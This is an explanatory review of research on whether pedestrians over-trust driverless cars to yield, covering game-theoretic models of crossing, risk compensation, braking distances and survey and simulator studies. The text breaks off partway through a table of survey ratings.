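# Do pedestrians trust driverless cars too much? The expectation that the car will always yield, and its effect on road crossing

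## What does it mean to trust a driverless car too much?

A driverless car needs no human driver, at least within a set area. Automation is usually rated on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5. Driverless cars are those at levels 4 and 5. A level 4 car drives itself only within limits, such as one mapped part of a city, while a level 5 car would drive itself on any road in any conditions.

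The driverless cars that pedestrians meet today are mostly robotaxis, which carry paying passengers within a fixed service area. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). State figures show that it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Chinese company Baidu had expanded its Apollo Go service to 30 cities by October (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), though that count seems to include places such as London where Baidu is still testing.

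Engineers program driverless cars to avoid hitting people, and most observers expect them to follow traffic law more strictly than human drivers do. A pedestrian who knows this may conclude that the car will always yield, that is, slow or stop to let the pedestrian cross first, and might then step out sooner or stop watching the traffic. In their review of earlier research, Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, conjecture that people who assume a driverless car will always stop may take greater risks around it, such as crossing before it has given any clear sign of stopping. They surveyed 212 people online about their intention to cross, but did not study actual crossing because level 5 (fully automated) cars are not yet widespread.

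### How pedestrians judge an ordinary car

Traffic lights mostly determine who goes first. At an unsignalised crossing, which has no lights, pedestrians have to predict what the car will do. They also have to do this when jaywalking, which means crossing away from a marked crossing or when cars have the right of way.

Motamedi and colleagues describe how pedestrians usually predict what a car will do. Pedestrians first judge the car's speed, distance and driving style, and the size of the gap in traffic. If they are still unsure, they look to the driver for confirmation through eye contact or a wave. They also copy other pedestrians, although it is hard to say how much, since two people who step out together may both be responding to the same gap.

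A yielding cue is anything that shows a car will yield, such as early braking or a driver's nod. The timing of the braking matters a good deal. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a defensive driving style, in which the car starts to slow well before it reaches the pedestrian, with an aggressive one, in which it brakes late and hard or even speeds up. A car that brakes late may still stop in time, but for several seconds the pedestrian can't tell whether it will.

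The time gap is the number of seconds until the next car reaches the pedestrian's crossing line, and it depends on the car's distance and speed. A car 40 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h, or 22 mph) leaves a time gap of 40 ÷ 10 = 4 seconds. At twice the speed, it leaves 2 seconds. The critical gap is the shortest time gap in which a pedestrian is willing to cross. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from the gaps that people refuse and take.

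Suppose a woman walking at 1.4 metres per second wants to cross a single lane 4.2 metres wide, which takes her 3 seconds. If her critical gap, the shortest gap she will accept, is 5 seconds, she lets a car that is 4 seconds away go by. If it is 3.5 seconds, she crosses in front of that car and clears the lane with a second to spare, even if the car never slows down. If it is 2 seconds, she will also step out in front of a car that is 2.5 seconds away, and will still be in its path when it arrives unless it brakes. She depends only on her own judgement of speed and distance when her critical gap is above 3 seconds, but when it is below 3 seconds she depends on the car to yield, whether or not she realises it.

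Pedestrians can still judge a driverless car by its speed, distance, braking, indicators and horn, but they can't confirm that judgement as they usually would, through the driver's eye contact, facial expressions and hand gestures. External signals, which are lights or text on the outside of the car, are an attempt to replace these missing cues. It is unclear how serious the loss is. Motamedi and colleagues think it may expose pedestrians to more danger. However, in a hidden-driver study by Fuest and colleagues, which Jayaraman and colleagues describe, pedestrians could generally tell from the way the car moved whether it was going to stop. The driver in that study wore a car-seat costume so that the car looked driverless.

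Not having a driver's face to check could make pedestrians more or less cautious. Those who are unsure may wait, while those who are certain that driverless cars always stop may feel no need for confirmation. The worry about over-trust is about the second group.

### Trust is an attitude, crossing is an act

Most researchers in this field take their definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Jayaraman and colleagues apply this definition to pedestrians, whose goal is to cross the street and for whom the agent is the car. A pedestrian walking past an empty parked car doesn't need to trust it because she has nothing to be uncertain about, but when she crosses in front of a moving car,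 she doesn't know what it will do and could be hurt if she guesses wrong.

Motamedi and colleagues list four things a pedestrian has to trust a driverless car to do: detect her, recognize that she means to cross, stop, and stay stopped until she reaches the far side. She could have good reason to trust the car to do one of these but not another.

How much pedestrians trust a driverless car doesn't always match how they behave around it. Someone who is late for work may hurry across in front of a car they distrust, while someone who trusts the car completely may let it pass because they are in no hurry. Jayaraman and colleagues measured both trust and behavior in 30 people, nearly all of them students, who wore virtual reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that allows movement in any direction. The participants crossed in front of driverless cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively,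 with and without traffic lights. Self-reported trust correlated strongly with several behaviors, including where participants looked, how close they came to a collision and how long they spent jaywalking. So trust and behavior are related to some extent, at least for young people in a simulation where no car can hurt them.

Inferring trust from behaviour is much harder. Jayaraman and colleagues cite research by Asaithambi and colleagues on an intersection with human-driven cars, before and after it got a traffic signal. Afterwards, pedestrians accepted shorter time gaps and crossed closer to the cars, which looks like trust. They also waited longer and walked more slowly. Jayaraman and colleagues count these as signs of trust too, but a longer wait could just as well mean that people were obeying a red light. In contrast, Hatfield and Murphy found that pedestrians were more distracted at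 crossings without signals, where they had less reason to relax.

A different problem with surveys is that "trust" can mean several things. Motamedi and colleagues define it as how comfortable people would feel if they, or someone they love, crossed in front of a driverless car, together with their general trust in such cars. Comfort differs from believing that the car will yield, since a parent can think the car will almost certainly stop and still hate the idea of their child walking in front of it. Comfort scores therefore neither establish nor rule out the belief that the car will yield, on which the over-trust argument depends.

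It helps to separate four kinds of evidence: what people believe, what they say they would do, what they do in a simulator and what they do on a street. In Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape actions. Psychologists who use the theory expect the four to be related but not identical, because habit, time pressure and traffic also affect what people do.

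### When reliance becomes misuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called over-reliance on automation "misuse". People misuse a machine when they leave it a task it can't handle or stop checking its work. The opposite, "disuse", is neglecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley were writing mainly about people who operate machines, such as pilots. The term "misuse" doesn't fit pedestrians perfectly, because they have no controls and never chose to use the car. But a pedestrian who stops looking at the traffic is failing to monitor the machine, much as a pilot does who stops looking at the instruments.

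Over-trust means relying on a car to yield more than its actual behaviour warrants. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliably the car yields in the situation at hand. Because both definitions compare the pedestrian's trust with the car's behaviour, nobody can identify over-trust by watching the pedestrian alone. Stepping out boldly in front of a car is over-trust if the car often fails to yield, but not if it yields every time.

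"The situation at hand" matters as much as the rest of the definition. Suppose a driverless car yields in 999 of 1,000 encounters at a marked crossing, but in only 600 of 1,000 when somebody walks out from between two parked vans. A pedestrian who expects it to yield practically every time in both places has well-calibrated trust at the crossing but trusts it far too much between the vans. One who expects it to yield 600 times in 1,000 everywhere is right about the vans but needlessly wary at the crossing. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows such differences in what a machine can do. General attitudes to driverless cars, which are the easiest to measure in surveys, reveal little about resolution.

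Some of these differences don't depend on how good the software is. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 10² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 7 metres, to stop, plus the distance it covers while detecting the pedestrian. If the car can only brake, no software can prevent it from hitting someone who steps out 5 metres ahead.

The word "warrants" in the definition is also imprecise. Even if a car yields 999 times in 1,000, a commuter who relies on it completely twice a day would meet a failure about once every 500 days, on average. Whether the car's reliability warrants complete reliance depends on what happens when it fails to yield, which depends largely on whether the commuter is still watching. A pedestrian who sees that the car is not slowing can often step back, so someone who expects it to yield is much safer watching it than looking at a phone.

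### The over-trust claim in four links

Put together, the claim that pedestrians trust driverless cars too much is a chain of four statements:

1. People believe that a driverless car will yield to them.
2. The belief makes them cross sooner or watch the traffic less.
3. The car sometimes does not yield, or cannot.
4. Harm follows.

Each statement can be false while the others are true. People may believe that the car will stop but still cross as they always have, out of habit. They may also cross sooner for reasons unrelated to the belief. If robotaxis brake earlier and more gently than human drivers, a pedestrian who steps out promptly may just be reading the braking correctly, as she would with any car. To separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the braking, a researcher has to show people the same driving with and without a visible driver.

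The end of the chain lends itself to rough arithmetic. Let Δ be the increase in the share of encounters in which the pedestrian relies on the car to yield, *f* the chance that the car then fails to, and *h* the chance that such a failure injures someone. If other crossings carry negligible risk, then

extra injuries per encounter ≈ Δ × *f* × *h*

With made-up values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, the result is one extra injury in 10,000 encounters. If *f* were zero, any amount of boldness would be harmless. But the three factors are probably not independent. People who step out later and closer leave the car less room to brake, which raises *f*, and people who have stopped watching cannot jump back, which raises *h*. A change in behaviour could therefore cause disproportionately more injuries, and a failure rate measured among cautious pedestrians would be too low for careless ones.

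Over-trust could also cause some injuries even if driverless cars reduced injuries overall. Of the 1.19 million people who die on the world's roads each year, more than half are pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, according to World Health Organization figures that Motamedi and colleagues cite. Human error plays a part in many of those deaths. If driverless cars hit fewer people per mile than human drivers do, over-trust might reduce that gain without cancelling it. A fall in crashes would therefore not show that pedestrians' trust is well calibrated. One pedestrian's death in front of a robotaxi would show that trust is too high only if there was evidence of what that person expected the car to do.

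## Why might a belief that cars always yield make crossing riskier?

A pedestrian who expects every driverless car to stop has less reason to wait for a safe gap. Planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analyzed this incentive in a 2016 paper, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, and much of the later research starts from it. The cars in his model always yield, but the danger comes from over-trust, when pedestrians expect a real car to yield and it doesn't.

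### The crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) summarises Millard-Ball's model, which replaces the drivers with a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. The pedestrian can cross or wait, and the car can yield or drive on. Each side benefits from going first, but a collision is the worst outcome for both.

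Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *“Game over” for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic*, rank the four outcomes of the game for each player, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Here is their ranking applied to a crosswalk, with the pedestrian's payoff first and the car's second:

| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |

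If the car is going to yield, the pedestrian should cross (4 beats 3), and if it is going to drive on, she should wait (2 beats 1). So there are two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing their own move alone. Either she crosses and the car yields, or she waits and the car drives on.

With human drivers, local habit largely determines whether the pedestrian or the car goes first. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* gives the example of Manhattan, where pedestrians often insist on their right of way and drivers expect them to. In many other places, pedestrians let the car go first even when the law gives them priority, because they have far more to lose and can't be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention.

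If everyone knows that a driverless car will yield, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. The pedestrian is choosing between 4 and 3, so she crosses. Millard-Ball points out that a good way to win at chicken is to be someone who would rather die than swerve. A driverless car is in the opposite position because it is already programmed to yield.

This result doesn't depend much on the exact ranking. Bjørnskau and colleagues think that most real encounters are closer to a related game called Leader, in which a standoff is worse than letting the other player go first, because the two must then decide again who goes first. In that game, crossing in front of a car that will certainly yield is still the best move, with a payoff of 4 compared with 2 for waiting.

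Millard-Ball predicts mainly delay to cars, and not injuries. He writes that pedestrians can "cross with impunity", provided that speeds and sight distances leave the car enough room to brake. City-centre traffic would slow to a crawl or seize up, and some trips would shift to walking and cycling. Cities might respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another of his scenarios, in which people keep driving themselves because it is faster. He was less dramatic in an interview for The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), where he said that driverless cars would still be viable in cities, only slower. (The prospect of endless delay has led some researchers, including Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, to propose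 that cars should sometimes refuse to yield.)

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) assigns payoffs to a similar game between a car and a cyclist at a zebra crossing. The cyclist gains 20 points for riding across in front of a car that stops and loses 500 for riding into a collision. In the simulated solution, the cyclist rides out in front of a human-driven car only about 6% of the time, but always does so in front of a driverless one. Simulated collisions still fell as the share of driverless cars rose. This offers little reassurance, because it follows from the chosen payoffs, which make stopping the driverless car's best move whatever the cyclist does, so the simulated driverless cars never hit anyone.

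Another of their simulations comes closer to modelling over-trust. A jaywalker decides whether to cross by estimating whether an approaching human driver can brake in time, and assumes the driver has an average reaction time of about one second. When the drivers' actual reaction times varied, the jaywalker expected too quick a reaction about 3% of the time, and collisions occurred 0.036% of the time. The collisions came from a mistaken belief about the car, and Millard-Ball's game leaves out such beliefs.

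Real people may not behave as the game predicts. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator and had 32 pairs of people negotiate who would go first, 40 times per pair. Behaviour varied a lot between pairs and did not match the Nash equilibrium. A model in which people gradually build up a preference, from imperfect guesses about the other player, had an error about two-thirds lower than that of a standard game-theoretic model. All the drivers were human, so the experiment does not test what happens when the pedestrian is sure that the car will yield. But it does suggest that the game is more reliable as a description of an incentive than as a forecast of what any particular pedestrian will do.

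### When crossing seems worth the risk

In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball describes crossing the street as an instantaneous calculation of the odds of survival, which the pedestrian weighs against the time she would save. In its simplest form, she crosses if

time saved > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H*

where *p* is the chance she gives the car of yielding, *q* is the chance that it hits her if it doesn't yield, and *H* is the harm of being hit. Both sides need the same unit, so let *H* be the number of seconds of waiting that she would put up with to avoid being hit.

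Suppose crossing now would save her 30 seconds. If the car doesn't yield, she can nearly always hurry or step back, so *q* is 1 in 1,000. Let *H* be a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. If she thinks the car has a 0.90 chance of yielding, the right-hand side is 0.10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100 seconds, which is more than the 30 she would save, so she waits. If she thinks the chance is 0.99, the right-hand side is only 10 seconds, so she crosses.

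The pedestrian's perceived risk of being hit has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. But if the car yields 90% of the time, her actual risk from crossing is still 1 in 10,000. She now crosses to save 30 seconds, though she would wait up to 100 seconds to avoid that risk if she knew its true size.

The rule depends on the chance that the car fails to yield, which drops from 10% to 1% when the probability of yielding rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The step from 0.99 to 1 matters even more. If the car is certain to yield, the right-hand side is zero, and saving a single second justifies stepping out in front of it, however fast it is going. Everyday experience is a poor guide to whether a car always yields or nearly always does, because a car that yields 90% of the time still has about a 12% chance of yielding 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

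Pedestrians don't do this calculation at the kerb, but the argument only requires them to be more willing to cross when they are more confident that the car will yield.

### What braking can and cannot do

The belief that cars always yield leaves out the case where a car brakes for a pedestrian but can't stop in time. This is more likely at higher speeds, because doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance.

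Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions*, give figures for the defensive, normal and aggressive driving styles in their virtual street. All the cars approached at 15.6 metres per second (35 mph), and they braked at up to 3, 5 and 8 metres per second squared respectively. Here are the distances these rates imply, with an assumed delay of half a second before a car starts to brake, and the speed at which each car would reach someone who steps out 20 metres ahead:

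| Braking rate (m/s²) | Braking distance | Stopping distance with 0.5 s delay | Speed on reaching a person 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 m | 48 m | 13 m/s |
| 5 | 24 m | 32 m | 11 m/s |
| 8 | 15 m | 23 m | 7 m/s |

Even with the hardest braking, the car hits her. It travels 7.8 metres during the delay, which leaves 12.2 metres for braking, so it hits her at √(15.6² − 2 × 8 × 12.2), or about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). This happens about 1.6 seconds after she steps out. At a normal walking pace, she has gone a little over 2 metres by then and is near the middle of the lane.

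The aggressive cars in the virtual street reacted to a pedestrian only within 10 metres, but they needed 15 metres to stop from full speed. A participant who counted on a car at full speed to stop would have been wrong, because it would still be moving at about 9 metres per second when it reached someone standing in its path, however hard it braked.

A human driver would probably do worse in the same emergency. Michieli and Badia use a worst-case reaction time of 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 56 km/h travels 23 metres. The driver would therefore hit a person 20 metres ahead at full speed, before starting to brake. They cite World Health Organization figures that about 10% of people hit at 30 km/h are fatally injured, and about 50% at 45 km/h. So once a pedestrian has stepped into the road, the driverless car is much less dangerous. But if she believes it will always yield, she can end up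 stepping out when she would have waited for a human-driven car. In this example, she would then be hit at 25 km/h instead of not being hit at all.

Cars stop in a much shorter distance at lower speeds. At 30 km/h, with the same half-second delay and the hardest braking, a car stops in about 8.5 metres, well short of someone 20 metres ahead. Millard-Ball's condition about braking distance is therefore fairly reasonable for the slow, crowded streets he mostly has in mind, but much less so for a 35 mph road.

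### Do people use up extra safety?

The second step in the over-trust argument, that believing cars will yield leads people to cross less carefully, resembles an older road safety theory called risk compensation. The theory holds that people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which offsets some or all of its benefit. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) connects it to Millard-Ball's argument. In a lecture reviewing the theory, James Hedlund describes people as "using up" the additional safety. The economist Sam Peltzman made an early case for it in 1975, concluding that US safety standards for cars had brought no overall benefit because people in safer cars drove more intensively.

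Gerald Wilde went further with risk homeostasis, the theory that each person has a preferred level of risk and adjusts their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to it. Under the decision rule, a pedestrian who used to think that cars yield 90% of the time, and now thinks 99%, can become ten times more careless without feeling less safe. For instance, she might look at her phone as she crosses, which raises her chance of being hit by a car that doesn't yield from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. She still perceives an overall risk of 1 in 10,000. If cars now yield 99% of the time, she is right, but her carelessness has cancelled out the safety gain. If they still yield only 90% of the time, her actual risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times what it was.

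Researchers have argued for decades about whether this effect is real. The case for the theory in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless) includes evidence from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Crashes fell for a while, apparently because drivers were more careful until they found that the change was less dangerous than they had feared. This is decent evidence that perceived risk affects driving, but it doesn't show that people have a fixed target level of risk. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, concluded from its literature review that changes in behaviour sometimes offset the intended effects of safety measures.

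*Give PrEP a chance*, an article about the same argument in HIV prevention, says Peltzman's findings have since been proven wrong. The dispute over seat belts has been especially bitter. The geographer John Adams argued that Britain should repeal its seat-belt law, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, told readers not to believe people like him until they produced credible evidence. In *Risk compensation deniers*, Adams (2007) replied that he had first published such evidence in 1982.

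Researchers also disagree about whether bicycle helmets lead people to take more risks. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave laboratory tests to people wearing an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks, even though the helmet could not protect them from anything in the tests. This is hard to explain as risk compensation and may have more to do with unconscious associations. Evidence from actual cycling is weaker. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, an Israeli study, cites one experiment in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, reports that adjusting for possible risk compensation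 barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

On this evidence, people probably do take more risks in some situations when they feel safer, but there is little support for the claim that this usually cancels out the whole safety benefit. It is also unclear how well findings about seat belts and helmets apply to crossing the road. The temptation to take risks may be stronger for pedestrians, because stepping out in front of a car that yields immediately gets them across sooner, while a cyclist gains little from crashing in a helmet.

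Trusting cars too much can make crossing riskier even if people don't take enough extra risks to cancel out real safety improvements. Suppose that cars go from failing to yield 10% of the time to failing 1% of the time, and that people respond by making twice as many crossings that depend on the car yielding. If nothing else changes, they are hit a fifth as often as before. But if they make twice as many of these crossings because they wrongly believe that the cars have improved, they are hit twice as often.

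### When relying on the car is sensible

Relying on a car to yield is not over-trust if the car can see the pedestrian, has room to stop and is the only vehicle she needs to worry about. Waiting for such a car just wastes time. Pedestrians already rely on human drivers to stop at marked crossings, and traffic would be worse if they didn't. But a pedestrian can't always tell whether a car can see her and stop in time, or whether another vehicle poses a danger.

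A car cannot start reacting to a pedestrian behind a parked van until she comes into view. If she appears 15 metres ahead of the car in the last row of the table, it hits her at about 11 metres per second (41 km/h), unless it had slowed down beforehand. Even with a clear view, the car may not recognise her at once. With an extra half-second of delay, the same car hits a person 20 metres ahead at 13 metres per second, nearly twice the impact speed without the delay. If it never recognises her, it doesn't brake for her.

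Wet roads reduce grip. If rain cut the hardest available braking from 8 to 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would grow from 23 to 32 metres. A pedestrian who had learned on dry days how late she could step out, and did the same in the rain, would leave the car 9 metres too little room to stop.

Even if a driverless car stops, the car in the next lane may not, and its driver may not see a pedestrian walking out from behind the stopped car. Making both cars driverless wouldn't necessarily solve this. In the virtual street that Jayaraman and colleagues built, all the cars were set to stop for a pedestrian in their own lane, but only the defensive ones also stopped for a pedestrian in the other lane. The normal ones slowed to 7 metres per second, and the aggressive ones continued at full speed.

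Finally, she has to know which cars are driverless. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, notes that Millard-Ball's argument depends on this, and that Volvo planned to leave the driverless cars in its pilot programme unmarked. Pedestrians who are unsure may wait, so a confident mistake is more dangerous. Suppose that driverless cars yield 99% of the time and human drivers 50% of the time, and that one in ten of the cars she takes to be driverless has a human driver. Then the cars she relies on fail to yield 5.9% of the time, almost six times as often as she expects, even though she is right about how often driverless cars yield.

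## Do pedestrians believe that driverless cars will stop for them?

Many people probably expect a driverless car to try to stop for them, but there is little direct evidence that they expect it to stop every time. Some researchers treat it as an established finding that people expect this, but the references behind the claim lead back to an assumption. There is much more evidence about how safe people feel, and most of it suggests they feel slightly less safe crossing in front of a driverless car than in front of a human-driven one.

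### Where the "always stop" finding comes from

In their literature review, Motamedi and colleagues wrongly credit a 2020 paper by Jayaraman and colleagues with finding that pedestrians expected fully automated cars always to stop for them. Jayaraman and colleagues do write in their introduction that driverless cars, unlike human-driven ones, "are expected to always stop for pedestrians", but they cite another work for this. Their virtual-street experiment measured how participants walked and where they looked, not what they expected the cars to do.

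They cite Millard-Ball's paper on the crosswalk as a game of chicken, which presents a theoretical model, not a survey of pedestrians. In Millard-Ball's summary, the pedestrian "knows" what the car will do, which is a reasonable assumption for a model but isn't evidence about what real pedestrians think.

So one paper turned an assumption about an ideally informed pedestrian into a general expectation, and the next presented it as an empirical finding. Many pedestrians could still believe that driverless cars will stop for them. But Motamedi and colleagues base their warning about over-trust partly on this supposed finding, and a reader who trusted their review would think that the first step in the over-trust argument had already been established.

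### Built to yield, able to see, safe to cross

A pedestrian who says "the car will stop for me" may mean at least three things: that engineers built the car to yield, that it will detect her in particular, or that she would feel safe walking in front of it. *Pedestrians' Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars* (Guerra, Dong and Daziano, 2023) compares stepping out in front of a driverless car to sticking an arm between closing lift doors. Even with lift doors, someone may know that they are designed to reopen and still doubt that the sensor will notice a thin dog lead.

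Questionnaires often mix these beliefs together. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a survey of 603 people about convoys of automated trucks, is more careful than most. It has separate statements on whether autonomous vehicles can detect pedestrians well, whether the respondent becomes more vigilant as an autonomous truck approaches, and whether she would feel more comfortable using her phone while crossing in front of one. Another statement is about crossing in front of oncoming vehicles because they will stop, but it concerns the respondent's ordinary walking habits and vehicles in general, so agreeing with it doesn't show what she expects of a driverless vehicle.

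People can think well of driverless cars overall and still have doubts about how they behave around pedestrians. In a questionnaire for *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study, 81.5% of participants believed that automated vehicles improve safety and intended to use them, but only 36% fully trusted the way the vehicles interact with others and their safety in operation. The 36% probably leaves out many people who trust the cars a fair amount, but not fully. While 82.5% were unconcerned about malfunctions or interference with human-driven vehicles, only 42% were unconcerned about encounters with people on foot or on bikes, and 30% were worried.

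### Do people feel safer around driverless cars?

Guerra and colleagues surveyed 1,003 residents of the Philadelphia and Seattle areas in spring 2023. They chose these areas because Philadelphia has a reputation for jaywalking and Seattle for avoiding it. In both places, about half of respondents said they felt less safe as pedestrians with driverless cars on the road than with conventional ones, and only around 14% felt safer.

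Before answering, all of the respondents had read that crash-avoidance technology lets driverless cars stop for pedestrians automatically, so the survey can't measure how many people would have believed this unprompted. It does suggest that telling people a car is built to stop is not enough to make them feel safe. Some respondents may not have believed the description. Others may have believed that the cars were designed to stop but doubted that the technology would work when they needed it.

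Respondents also chose between five ways of managing how driverless cars and pedestrians share the street. Slightly over a third wanted to disable self-driving functions in areas with many pedestrians, and about a quarter wanted to limit driverless cars to 30 mph on urban streets. About 16% preferred fences or other barriers, 14% preferred stricter enforcement of jaywalking laws, and even fewer wanted cities to change nothing. Guerra and colleagues suggest that these preferences may reflect mistrust of the technology. They may also reflect self-interest, since someone who trusted the cars completely could still prefer restrictions on cars over restrictions on walking.

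When asked about driverless cars in general, people may imagine different kinds of driving. *Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by changing only the label. The researchers showed 1,133 people in British Columbia the same eight short clips of a pedestrian and a car meeting at an unsignalised crossing. The clips showed ordinary cars filmed in Vancouver in 2018, but the researchers told each participant that four of the cars, chosen at random, were self-driving. About half the participants saw each clip with each label, so a consistent difference in ratings had to come from the label. The analysis covers the 1,091 participants whom the researchers judged to have believed the labels.

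On average, people who thought a car was self-driving gave slightly lower ratings for how adequately it yielded, how safe the pedestrian was and how comfortable she felt. Gill and colleagues converted this effect into passing time, the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Each extra second of passing time raised the comfort rating by 1.12 points, while the self-driving label lowered it by 0.45 points. A driverless car would therefore have to leave 0.4 seconds (0.45 ÷ 1.12) more than a human-driven one for the average person to find the encounter equally comfortable. It would have to leave 0.25 seconds more for an equal yielding rating and 0.11 seconds more for an equal safety rating.

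These differences are small. In earlier research at the same locations, Gill and colleagues found that pedestrians needed 1.2 seconds more from human-driven cars than from bicycles to feel equally comfortable, which is three times the effect of the self-driving label.

The study's other main result reflects how much people differ from the average. A driverless car would have to leave 3.7 seconds more than a human-driven one for 85% of people to find it at least as comfortable. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers estimated each person's bias from only eight ratings. The typical standard error of these estimates was 3.16 points for comfort, compared with a standard deviation of 3.84 points across the sample, so much of the apparent variation is noise. If the true biases follow a bell curve, removing the noise would reduce the 3.7 seconds to roughly 2 to 2.5.

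Gill and colleagues also divided the population by the size of the comfort bias. They classed 41% as sceptics, whose bias against self-driving cars was equivalent to at least one second, 34% as optimists, with a bias at least that large in the cars' favour, and the other 25% as neutral. The noise exaggerates this split too, but some people probably do judge the same driving more favourably when they think a computer is responsible. They are the people most likely to trust driverless cars too much. However, participants already knew what the car had done when they rated a clip, whereas a pedestrian at the kerb has to predict it.

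Participants' enthusiasm for the technology correlated only weakly with their bias in these ratings (about 0.1), so an opinion poll showing that people welcome driverless cars would reveal little about how they judge a particular encounter. Men were more enthusiastic than other participants about self-driving cars, yet judged the clips with that label more harshly. Gill and colleagues suggest that men may have held the cars to a higher standard.

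*Assessing Pedestrians' Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2019) covers five studies with 4,819 participants recruited online. Only the first three, with 1,595 participants, compared driverless cars with human-driven ones. Participants imagined arriving at a four-way intersection without traffic lights, where a car had stopped at a stop sign and both they and the car needed to cross. The researchers told some of them that the car had a licensed human driver and others that it was driverless.

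Americans were less willing to cross in front of the driverless car in all three studies. The car had already stopped, so they didn't have to predict whether it would brake, but they couldn't be sure that it had detected them and would stay where it was. Their reluctance therefore seems to reflect doubt about whether the car had detected them more than doubt about whether it was built to yield, although some may have been unsure who should go first.

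Participants who read about the driverless car also reported more fear, which statistically accounted for some of the difference in willingness to cross among both men and women. Winter and colleagues measured fear and willingness in the same session, so the result doesn't prove that fear caused the reluctance. People who have already decided not to cross may describe themselves as more afraid.

The first study also included people in India, who were more willing to cross than Americans overall and about equally willing whether or not the car had a human driver. So the American reluctance isn't universal. As a possible explanation, Winter and colleagues cite earlier research in which Indians were more willing than Americans to take risks in uncertain situations. People may also compare driverless cars with the human drivers they know, and so worry less about driverless cars where they expect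 little of human drivers.

However, Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), as summarised by Winter and colleagues, found that pedestrians considered a confrontation with a driverless car less risky than one with a human-driven car. The wording may have influenced this result, because "confrontation" suggests an aggressive driver, and a driverless car has no driver to get angry.

### Would they cross more readily?

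Much of the research on crossing intentions uses Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, a pedestrian's intention to cross depends on three things: whether she thinks crossing is a good idea, whether she believes people she cares about would approve, and how much control she thinks she has, including how easy she expects crossing to be. The belief that a car will yield could make crossing seem both wiser and easier, though the theory doesn't treat it as a separate factor.

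*Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best survey evidence for the argument that pedestrians trust driverless cars too much. The researchers asked 493 people in Australia about risky crossing situations. Respondents trusted fully automated cars more than human-driven ones and saw less risk in crossing in front of them. In some situations, but not all, they were also more willing to cross in front of the automated cars. People with more trust had stronger intentions to cross.

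Motamedi and colleagues also credit this survey with finding that people expected automated cars to yield more readily than human drivers. That would be closer than most survey results to a belief that the cars will always yield, though still well short of it. They add that this belief "prompted pedestrians to engage in riskier behavior", but Zhao and colleagues used a questionnaire, so they measured intentions, not behaviour.

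*Getting in the path of the robot* (Kaye, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the same theory in another Australian survey, with 485 respondents. Younger people had stronger intentions to cross in front of a fully automated car. Age was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included the theory's components, which suggests that younger people are more willing to cross because they think differently about crossing.

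The survey by Motamedi and colleagues shows how modest trust can be. Their 212 respondents, who were mostly in the US and had an average age of 29, watched a two-minute video about fully automated cars and then rated a series of statements from 1 to 5. Here are some of the average ratings, where 3 is the midpoint:

| Statement, in brief | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The cars are generally reliable | 3.10 |
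| I would feel safe crossing in front of one | 3.05 |
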